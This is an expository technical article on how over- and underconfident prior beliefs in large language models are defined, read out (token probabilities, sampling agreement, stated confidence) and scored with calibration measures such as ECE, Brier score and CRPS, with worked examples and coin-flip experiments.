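# Miscalibrated Priors in Large Language Models: Over- and Underconfidence in Starting Beliefs and How It Is Measured

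## What a starting belief is in a language model, and what makes it over- or underconfident

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to assign probabilities to what comes next. Before a prompt supplies any evidence on a question, the model already assigns some answers more probability than others. Statisticians call this starting distribution a prior. A prior is miscalibrated when its probabilities do not match how often the answers turn out to be true. An overconfident prior has probabilities too close to 0 or 1, or covers too narrow a range of values, while an underconfident prior has probabilities too close to even or covers too wide a range.

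*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for adults with agitation. The correct answer was 30 mg. With only the question in the prompt, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, which was its prior. With a page of drug information added, it answered 30 mg. When the researchers changed the maximum on the page to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 300 mg or 3 mg, it went back to 20 mg.

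Take the claim that the maximum is 30 mg. The prior is the probability GPT-4o gives that claim with only the question in view. The page is the evidence, and the posterior is the probability after GPT-4o has taken the page into account. Between them stands the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable it is that a drug reference would print "30 mg" if the claim is true than if it is false. For a carefully edited reference that ratio is large. Bayes' rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* describes as a simple formula for calculating conditional probabilities, connects the terms. For a claim H and evidence E it reads, in odds form:

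$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A prior of 20% is therefore odds of 1 to 4, and a likelihood ratio of 8 raises those odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. With log-odds, defined as log(p/(1−p)), the multiplication becomes addition.

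The rule leaves two explanations for the 300 mg case. GPT-4o's prior for 300 mg may have been very low, or the model may have given the page little weight because such an odd dose looked like a misprint. The answer alone is not enough to distinguish them. Across about 1,300 questions, Wu and colleagues found that models adopted the document's value less often the further it was from their first answer, and more often when that first answer had a low probability.

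### Prior to what?

A prior is the probability a model gives before seeing a particular piece of evidence, so the posterior from one step is the prior for the next. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built a benchmark around such a chain. Each item states a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. For a subset of items, they asked for the probability that the hypothesis is true, first with no evidence shown and then after each of up to sixteen experimental results. The probability with no evidence shown is the prior in the everyday sense. But they weigh the fifth result by the change in log-odds between the fourth result and the fifth, and the prior in that calculation is the probability after four results.

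A model has a starting belief even before it is shown any results. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, had several small open models complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", in fifty wordings, and every model favoured heads. Nothing in the prompts described the coin, so this preference came from training.

The wording of the prompt can also determine whether a model gives an informative prior at all. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, for priors on the coefficients of a regression, a statistical model that predicts an outcome from several features. Each coefficient measures how strongly the outcome moves with one feature. Given the features' real names, Claude Opus 4.7 returned specific guesses. When the researchers replaced the names with "feature_1",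 "feature_2" and so on, it returned a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one for every coefficient, on every draw.

The text a model generates before answering can also change its prior. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, sampled several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability repeatedly after each. In the two models they tested, about half of the variation in the answers on a given case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them, even though no new facts about the case had been added. A prior is therefore a property of a model and a prompt together, and a prior measured immediately may differ from one measured after extended reasoning.

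### Calibration for a claim and for a quantity

Calibration is a property of a collection of estimates. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses a definition in which a model's estimates are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the propositions to which it assigns 80% are true. A single probability for a yes-or-no claim is hard to fault, because one in five of the claims to which a calibrated model assigns 80% should be false. Chance processes are the exception. The right probability that a fair coin lands heads is 50%, so a single answer of 70% is wrong.

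A model is overconfident if only 60% of the claims to which it assigns an 80% probability are true, and underconfident if 95% of them are. The two are easy to confuse for probabilities below 50%. A model that assigns a 5% probability to claims of which 20% turn out to be true is also overconfident, because it is more certain that the claims are false than the results justify.

Some authors use these terms differently. Igoe and colleagues report "systematic underconfidence" in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, meaning that the models' probabilities were too low. Half of the hypotheses in their benchmark are true by construction, but the models' average probability was below 50%. A model that says 20% where 40% would be right is underconfident in this sense, because it has too little confidence in the hypothesis. By the definition above, the same model is overconfident, because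 20% is further from 50% than 40% is. The underlying problem is that its probabilities are centered on the wrong value.

For a quantity, such as a dose or a regression coefficient, the prior spreads probability over a range of values, and a calibration test checks how wide that range is. When a calibrated model is repeatedly asked for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value, 90% of its ranges contain it. An overconfident model's ranges are too narrow and contain the true value less often, while an underconfident model's are too wide and contain it more often. Zou and Liu found both problems in the spreads that models stated for coefficients, which contained the true value between 10% and 100% of the time.

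*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three ways psychologists have used the word "overconfidence": overestimating one's own performance, ranking oneself too high against others, and excessive precision in one's beliefs. A person can show one kind without another on the same task. On hard tasks, for example, people overestimate how well they did but also mistakenly believe they did worse than everyone else. A prior with too narrow a range is excessively precise, and a model can have that fault whether or not it overestimates its own test results.

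### Centre, strength and discrimination

A single calibration figure can hide faults that have different causes and need different fixes. The prior may be centred in the wrong place. It may also have the wrong strength, so that it takes too much or too little evidence to move it. And the model may have poor discrimination, meaning that its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

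Centre and strength are easiest to pull apart with a bent coin whose chance of heads nobody knows. The usual way to write down a prior for that chance is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which behaves as though its holder had already seen a heads and b tails. Its mean is a/(a+b). The sum a+b is its strength, which statisticians call the effective sample size: *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* glosses it as the number of observations a prior is worth. Updating is plain counting. After k heads in n flips, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a+k, b+n−k). For a mean p and a strength m the variance is p(1−p)/(m+1), a formula that *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* uses to set priors for medical tests. Beta(7,3) and Beta(70,30) share a centre and differ tenfold in strength:

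| | Beta(7,3) | Beta(70,30) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean chance of heads | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Strength (a+b) | 10 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Middle 95% of the distribution | 0.40 to 0.93 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| Mean after one flip, a tail | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Mean after ten flips, all tails | 0.35 | 0.64 |

A model with either prior would answer 70% when asked for the chance that the first flip lands heads, so that answer doesn't show how strong the prior is. To measure the strength, researchers have to ask the model for a whole distribution or show it some flips and see how far its answer moves.

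Whether Beta(7,3) or Beta(70,30) is overconfident depends on how the coins vary. Suppose the chance of heads varies across a mint's coins as Beta(7,3) describes. Someone who held Beta(70,30) about every coin would be badly overconfident, because the 95% range in the table would contain only about 46% of the true chances. If the coins followed Beta(70,30) instead, someone who held Beta(7,3) would be underconfident, because their 95% range would contain practically all of the true chances. In both cases 70% of first flips land heads, so both priors are perfectly calibrated on the yes-or-no question of whether the first flip will be heads. A model can therefore pass a calibration test on claims and fail one on quantities with the same prior.

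The strength of a belief also has little to do with how extreme its probability is. Beta(500,500) gives the next flip a 50% chance of heads, but it would take hundreds of flips to shift that estimate far. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) presents a design for simulated debaters that run on language models, in which a+b sets how stubborn an agent is. The first utterance an agent hears moves its credence 1/(a+b+1) of the way towards the view expressed, which is an eleventh for Beta(7,3) and about a hundredth for Beta(70,30).

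Separating a prior's centre from its strength helps in practice with real models. Zou and Liu kept the centres that models proposed for regression coefficients, discarded the models' stated spreads, and used the data to set how tightly to hold to each centre. That cut the harm from a wrong centre, measured against a plain prior centred on zero, to about a quarter. They also found that averaging twenty draws of a model's prior was no more accurate than using one, because the errors were nearly the same each time (correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across draws, paraphrases and vendors). A user who treats twenty replies as independent evidence therefore ends up with a much stronger prior whose centre is no more accurate.

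Discrimination is different again, since it depends only on the order in which a model ranks claims. In the biology benchmark of Igoe and colleagues, if one picks a true hypothesis and a false one at random, Claude Opus 5 gives the true one the higher probability about 75% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%, where guessing would manage 50%. So the models do know something. Yet their overall error was not significantly better than that of a forecaster who answers 50% to everything. That forecaster is, on a benchmark where half the hypotheses hold, perfectly calibrated and of no use whatever for choosing between them. (The models had seen some experimental results by then, so these are posteriors, but the distinction carries over to priors unchanged.)

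Poor calibration and poor discrimination therefore need different remedies. Fitting a curve that maps each stated probability to a corrected one removed most of the calibration error in that benchmark, but it could not change discrimination because such a curve keeps the hypotheses in the same order. Telling the models to start from a prior of 50% improved calibration slightly but made discrimination worse.

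### Whether a model has beliefs at all

A reader may object that a text predictor has no beliefs, and so cannot have overconfident ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms for credences, or degrees of belief: they should obey the laws of probability at any one time, and they should change by conditioning on new evidence. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that the first norm applies to some language models and that the second does not yet apply to any current model.

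Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model's internal states represent the world, which is itself disputed. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) defends the view that representations drive part of what models do. But representing something is not the same as believing it, because a belief is correct only if it is true. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if it is false, but someone who believes it does. The states of a model that has only learned to predict text are judged by how well they help predict text, and a false picture of the world that improved prediction would meet that standard. So a purely pre-trained model generally has no beliefs. Later training that rewards truthful answers can change the standard, and they think a model may then acquire beliefs that ought to cohere with one another.

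Language models fall short of revising their beliefs on evidence. A norm for responding to evidence presupposes that something counts as evidence for the model. Humans get evidence by perceiving the world or learning from others through communication, and language models by themselves do not perceive. Developers can change a model's beliefs by training it further or editing its weights, but these changes are made from outside and are not the model's response to reasons.

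This last step looks like the weakest. The argument includes communication among people's sources of evidence but then covers only perception. A page of drug information in a prompt is much like testimony, and GPT-4o's answer changed with the page's contents, in a way that depended on how plausible they were. This doesn't prove that the norm applies, but anyone arguing that it doesn't needs to explain why text in a prompt should not count as evidence.

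Other philosophers attribute beliefs more readily. Interpretationist theories hold that a system has beliefs if and only if attributing beliefs to it makes sense of its behaviour, perhaps with some background conditions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that all viable theories in this family, along with those that identify belief with narrow behavioural dispositions, imply that language agents (systems that use a language model to act) have beliefs and desires. A drawback is that some versions imply that thermometers have beliefs too. Smolin and Wilder based an experiment on this approach to belief and found that, for the most capable models, a single inferred degree of belief predicts a wide range of answers and decisions. They add that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

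Keeling and Street take an intermediate position. They hold that researchers who ascribe confidence to models mean it literally, that it is plausible but unproven that models have credences, and that even if they do, the usual techniques may not measure them. A percentage that a model writes is randomly sampled. The share of repeated answers that agree depends on sampling settings that the user picks. Output probabilities apply to fragments of words rather than to propositions.

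Most experimenters respond by making a weaker claim. In *BASIL*, a study of models that defer too readily to their users, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) define a model's beliefs as the probabilities it gives when asked. They treat these as "behavioral commitments" and assume nothing about inner states. Gupta and colleagues likewise test whether models' outputs behave in a Bayesian way, without claiming that the models are explicitly Bayesian. An insurer loses money if the rates in its mortality table are wrong, even though the table has no beliefs, and a model's stated probability of 80% can be too high in the same sense. Whether that probability also guides what the model does is a separate empirical question, and Yamin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that researchers should test this rather than assume it.

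If "prior" means an output, then a percentage that a model writes and a probability read from its output layer may differ for the same claim, and there is no inner credence to determine which is the real prior. We have to judge the reliability of each from its own track record.

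## Reading a probability out of a model and scoring it

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Researchers can look for a prior in these probabilities or use other methods that work from the text the model writes.

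### Token probabilities

Suppose a prompt offers two answers, A and B. The network gives "A" a probability of 0.54, "B" 0.18, and all other tokens (such as "The" or "I") a combined 0.28. Dividing 0.54 and 0.18 by their sum gives 75% for A and 25% for B. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, write this renormalisation over a set T of allowed answers as

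$$P_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T} p_j}$$

The division discards the other 0.28 of the probability. This does little harm when the allowed answers hold most of the probability, but if they hold only 2% in total, the result describes a reply the model would almost never give.

Multiplying token probabilities penalises longer answers, so many researchers take the geometric mean instead, as *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) does. For an answer whose two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.60. Geometric means needn't add up to 1 across the possible answers, so they aren't strictly probabilities. A correct answer's probability may also be split among several spellings.

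The order of the options can distort the reading. If heads gets 75% as option A and 55% as option B, its position is affecting the probability, and averaging over both orders is a sensible correction. Reasoning before the answer is a bigger problem. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" becomes much more probable, whatever the model's uncertainty was before. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare token probabilities with stated ones, but their prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, which creates this problem.

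Anyone can compute token probabilities for a model with downloadable weights. For commercial models, access depends on what the developer's interface returns. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced token probabilities for Google's Gemini models, but J_Kvt, a user of Google's developer forum, later reported getting none from two of them in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. OpenAI's interface does not return them for reasoning models, according to an error message in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, though a developer in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got them from those models with reasoning switched off. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models and could make the token comparison for three.

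### Sampling agreement

Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. If 14 of 20 replies say heads, the confidence in heads is 70%. This method needs only the model's text output, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that k samples take k times as much compute as one. With a reasoning model, each sample includes the full reasoning as well as the answer. Free-text replies also need a judge to decide which ones mean the same thing, and *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) uses a second language model for this.

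The result depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that divides the logits before the model draws a token. If a model gives two possible answers token probabilities of 70% and 30%, it picks the first about 70% of the time at temperature 1, 84% at 0.5 and 60% at 2. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so all its replies agree on every question. With ten samples, the measured share of replies that agree can only change in steps of 10 points, and it has a standard error of up to 16 points.

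Agreement between a model's repeated replies measures how consistent its answers are, and a model can be consistently wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models from different families 100 trivia questions and drew three extra replies to each question. One model answered nine questions wrong, and in four of those cases all three extra replies agreed with the wrong answer. The same happened in two of the other model's eight errors.

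### Stated confidence

A researcher can ask the model to write down a probability, which works with any model and takes only one reply. The request may cover a single answer, several guesses with a probability for each, or a full set of candidates whose probabilities must add up to 1. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) compares these formats and explains that the longer ones are used because a model asked for one number can focus on the answer it already prefers. In a hybrid method called P(True), the researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the token probability of "True".

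Small changes in a prompt's wording change the confidence a model states. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked about them again with equivalent prompts, the stated confidence shifted by 4 to 8 points on average. For 4% to 9% of answers, it crossed an 80% cut-off.

Models also tend to report a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a scale from 0 to 100. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of questions, and only 79% of those answers were right. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the reports stayed bunched near the top. For every model, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on a scale of 0 to 100, after accounting for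 the model's skill at the task. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of chat models' reports and 61% of reasoning models' reports were multiples of 5%, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities.

Rounding causes the most problems near 0% and 100%. A stated probability of 100% has infinite log-odds, so under Bayes' rule no finite amount of evidence could lower it. Analysts studying updating therefore have to replace it with something like 99%.

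### Verbal markers and requested distributions

Models also express confidence in phrases such as "almost certain" or "likely", which must be converted to numbers before they can be scored. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried two sets of values: the probabilities that 123 people in a social media survey attached to each phrase, and the model's actual accuracy when it used each phrase on a separate set of questions. For GPT-4 on science questions, switching from the survey values to the measured ones cut the calibration error from 0.148 to 0.028. Much of a phrase's apparent miscalibration can therefore come from the number assigned to it. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) argues for converting each phrase to a distribution, since a single number doesn't show how vague the phrase is.

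For a quantity, the researcher asks the model for the parameters of a distribution or for quantiles, such as the values it gives a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of not being exceeded. Zou and Liu asked for a mean and a standard deviation for each regression coefficient. If the distribution is assumed to be normal, a mean of 20 mg and a standard deviation of 5 mg imply a 90% range from 11.8 to 28.2 mg. This assumption makes the belief symmetric. Quantiles can describe a skewed belief, but a model may give them in an impossible order, and they don't specify the distribution beyond the lowest and highest values requested. Michael and colleagues asked for a guess at a person's age at death and then for the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. All these methods need only the model's text output, and wording and round numbers can distort the answers as they distort any stated probability.

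### Scores for claims

Let c be the confidence in an answer and z its outcome, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The signed calibration gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap in each group B, and averages these with weights for group size. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the form that most later studies use:

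$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean of (c − z)², where c is the model's confidence in an answer and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The log score is the mean of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so assigning confidence at random gives 0.5.

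Suppose a model writes 90% on ten questions and gets 7 right. The signed gap is 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.20. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier total and each wrong one 0.81, which makes 2.50 over ten questions, or a score of 0.25. When every answer in a group has the same confidence c and a share p of them is right, the score splits neatly:

$$\text{Brier} = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Miscalibration accounts for 0.04 of the Brier score of 0.25. The other 0.21 would remain even if the model had written 70%, the share of questions it got right. On ten more questions, the model writes 60% for each answer and gets 8 right.

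| | Answers at 90% | Answers at 60% | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 15 of 20 |
| Signed gap | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| Miscalibration part | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Remainder | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.185 |
| Log score (natural logarithm) | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Across all twenty answers, mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%. The overconfidence at 90% and the underconfidence at 60% cancel in the signed gap, but not in ECE, which takes absolute values before averaging. ECE doesn't show the direction of an error, so a study needs to report both measures. The AUROC of 0.43 shows that the model also tends to be slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

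A model that wrote 75% on all twenty would have an ECE of zero and a better Brier score, 0.1875, but an AUROC of only 0.5.

The Brier and log scores differ mostly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. Raising the probability assigned to a wrong answer from 90% to 99% increases the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the log penalty, from 2.3 to 4.6. At 100%, the log penalty is infinite.

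The signed gap measures overconfidence only when c is confidence in the answer the model chose. If c is the probability that a given claim is true, a positive gap means the probabilities are too high on average, which is an error in the centre of the prior. Replacing each claim whose probability is below 50% with its negation, so that 20% becomes 80%, makes the gap a measure of overconfidence again.

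### Scores for quantities

Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the ranges a model gave. It doesn't measure how useful those ranges are. A model could reach exactly 90% coverage by giving an absurdly wide range nine times out of ten and an absurdly narrow one the tenth time.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole distribution. Let F(x) be the probability the model gives to values up to x, and let y be the true value:

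$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dx$$

For any threshold x, the squared bracket is the Brier score for the claim that the quantity is at most x, so CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. Lower is better, and the score has the same units as the quantity. Suppose the true dose is 30 mg and the prior is a normal distribution centred on 20 mg. The CRPS is 7.3 mg with a standard deviation of 5 mg, 6.0 mg with 10 mg, and 6.6 mg with 20 mg. A guess of 20 mg with no spread scores 10 mg, its absolute error. The score penalises a range that is too narrow or too wide for the size of the error.

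### Temperature scaling

If a model's probabilities are too extreme in a regular way, one number can correct them. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that the same result follows from the probabilities alone, by raising each to the power 1/T and renormalising:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

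With two possible answers, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by T. At T = 3.3, a probability of 95% becomes 71% and 99% becomes 80%, while 50% stays the same. The favoured answer never changes, so temperature scaling doesn't affect accuracy and cannot correct a prior that leans the wrong way. Platt scaling, an older method for yes-or-no predictions, adds a constant shift that can correct such a prior.

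Researchers choose T on a separate set of questions with known answers, usually by minimising the log score. An overconfident model's probabilities imply a better log score than the model actually gets, and Mattei and Loureiro show that the fitted T makes the implied and actual scores equal. Another method picks the T at which mean confidence equals accuracy, which sets the signed gap to zero by definition. Both methods use the known answers to adjust the probabilities. The rescaled prior is therefore calibrated by construction, as far as adjusting a single number allows, and its good calibration is no evidence about the calibration of the model's original prior.

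Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) treated a prior this way in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, before studying how models revise it. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, and read the logits of the two answer letters. The T that minimised ECE was 3.3, so by this fit the model's raw log-odds were more than three times too large. After rescaling, ECE was 0.09, the Brier score 0.15 and AUROC 0.88. Mattei and Loureiro trace the use of T as a diagnostic to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same parameter to test whether probabilities varied too much or too little.

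An ECE of 0.09 remained after the correction because a single value of T can't fix errors that differ across confidence levels. If the model answers every calibration question correctly, the fit drives T to zero and makes the model fully confident in every later answer. A T fitted on one kind of question, or under one prompt, may also be wrong for another.

### Sampling error and grouping

With 100 answers and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. A 95% interval therefore extends about 8 points either side, and a measured gap of 5 points between confidence and accuracy could easily be chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers.

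Chance errors can be positive or negative in the signed gap, but ECE makes them all positive, so small samples inflate it. A perfectly calibrated model with 100 answers in ten groups of ten, each group with a true accuracy near 80%, would have an ECE of about 0.10 from chance alone. This makes it risky to compare ECEs from studies with different numbers of questions.

ECE also depends on how answers are grouped. With only two groups, below and above 50%, all twenty answers in the worked example would fall in the same group and ECE would drop from 0.20 to zero. Guo and colleagues used fifteen equal-width groups, and ten is also common. Michael and colleagues added an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%. Dai and Wang point out that models' habit of giving round numbers leaves many groups empty, so ten groups may in effect be only two or three. The grouping method can still matter little in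 practice. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) found that switching between several ways of estimating ECE changed the difference between two read-outs by less than 0.03, while changing the prompt moved it by about 0.29.

### Why ECE can be gamed

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which every event has a different true probability between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who knows these probabilities and reports them exactly makes a different prediction every time. If ECE groups only identical predictions, each event is alone in its group, where the outcome is 0 or 1, so the honest forecaster's ECE is at least 1/3. Someone who predicts 50% every time has one large group and an ECE close to zero. Wider groups shrink the honest forecaster's penalty but don't remove the incentive to report 50%. Hartline and colleagues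 prove that replacing a set of predictions with their average never raises ECE or any of the other standard calibration measures they examine.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true belief. The Brier score is proper. If the true probability is p and the report is r, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², which is smallest when r = p. In the example, the honest forecaster expects about 0.241 and the one who always writes 50% expects 0.250. The log score and CRPS are proper too.

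A drawback of proper scores is that they mix calibration with the difficulty of the questions. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can't expect to beat 0.25 on fair coin flips, so a Brier score means little without a comparison on the same questions. Hartline and colleagues designed a measure that rewards honesty and still shrinks to zero for a calibrated forecaster as the sample grows. It splits the predictions at a random cut-off, squares the total error on each side, and averages over all cut-offs. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) proves that such a measure no longer guarantees that honesty is rewarded when it is applied only to confidence in the chosen answer, which is the usual practice with language models. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no calibration measure can be exactly truthful when each outcome is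 revealed before the next prediction.

### How far the read-outs disagree

In 2023, Tian and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude models and an open Llama model, all trained on human ratings. The models' stated probabilities were usually better calibrated than agreement among ten sampled replies, often with half the ECE. For GPT-4 on trivia questions, ECE was 0.078 with sampling and 0.024 with stated probabilities. On science questions, asking GPT-4 for four guesses instead of one lowered the ECE of its stated confidence from 0.201 to 0.056. Tian and colleagues suspected that training on human ratings pushes probability onto the answers people prefer, which distorts the sampled frequencies. Some other studies found that stated confidence was worse calibrated than token probabilities or agreement.

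Kim and Kang explain part of the conflict. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, giving 20 combinations. They held each model's answer and stated confidence fixed, then read the token probability of that answer after different prompts. It averaged 15% after the question alone and 73% after the full prompt that had produced the answer and had also asked for a confidence. The same answers looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations with the question alone, and overconfident in all 20 with the full prompt.

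The prompt changed how token probability ranked the answers as well as its overall level. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the fuller prompt, against 0.70 for stated confidence. Changing the prompt also switched which read-out had the better ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations. Most of the shift in AUROC came from the instruction, and telling the model to give a short answer produced much of it. The effect was far smaller when the model chose among lettered options, and the better read-out by AUROC never switched. This favours lettered options for measuring a token-based prior. Larger models of up to 72 billion parameters also showed the shift, but Kim and Kang did not test closed models or reasoning before the answer.

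Stated confidence also did poorly in these tests. When Kim and Kang supplied a correct answer under a different accepted name, the model's confidence changed by 11 points on average. The model gave a correct answer only 6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong one.

Stated confidence had a much larger advantage on Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among samples. However, three extra replies allow only four levels of agreement, and each model gave only eight or nine wrong answers, so a few questions could change the result. The ranking is unclear on harder material. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31 against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but stated confidence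 was better for deciding which answers to discard. All the differences were within the margin of error. Michael and colleagues found similar ECEs for stated and token confidence in GPT-4o and two Llama models, although the token probabilities were higher. The distortion from prior reasoning affects their token figures, however.

Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt is neutral for measuring a token probability, and advise measuring it under the prompt in which it will be used. In a study of updating, this means measuring the prior and the posterior with the same instructions and answer format, so that only the evidence changes.

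## Experiments with coins and cards, where the right starting belief is known

With coins, the experimenter can set the odds, so the correct prior is known exactly. If the experimenter picks the coin's chance of heads at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, that prior is Beta(1,1). After k heads in n flips, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is then

$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

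If all possible biases of a coin are treated as equally likely at the start, the probability that the next flip lands heads is 50% before any flips and 80% after seven heads in eight. Researchers can therefore check a model's prior and its updated answer after each flip. Cards allow the same check, because counting the unseen cards gives exact probabilities for an opponent's hand.

### The heads bias

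The coin experiment by Gupta and colleagues, which several later studies build on, covered small open models such as Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Most came in two versions: a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned one, trained further to follow requests. For each of the fifty wordings, the researchers renormalised the token probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Some models split "tails" into two tokens, and there they multiplied the two probabilities. They measured error by total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences between the right probabilities and the model's:

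$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{o} \bigl|p^*(o) - \hat{p}(o)\bigr|$$

For a coin, the total variation distance (TVD) is the gap between the model's probability of heads and the true probability. A model that gives a fair coin a 70% chance of heads has a TVD of 0.20.

Every model favoured heads, some heavily. That prior could be badly calibrated for coin flips but still well calibrated for text, which is what a base model predicts. People may well write "heads" more often than "tails" after "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Gupta and colleagues see a sign of this in how "tails" is split into smaller tokens, which suggests that the word was too rare in the training text to get its own token.

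Telling the model the coin's bias removes most of this ambiguity. Gupta and colleagues added statements such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time." These had little effect on the base models, which still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% whatever X was. For a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, an answer of 70% is a TVD of 0.50. The instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when X was 0 or 100, but they still leaned towards heads. In the Pythia family, a set of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and the same training data, the larger models followed the stated bias no better than the smaller ones.

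Part of this failure comes from how the belief is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B a report of a coin's chance of heads. Its token probability for the next flip changed by only about 1 point for every 100-point change in the reported chance. But when they asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 flips, its answer followed the report almost exactly. Someone who measured only token probabilities would wrongly conclude that the report had almost no effect on the model.

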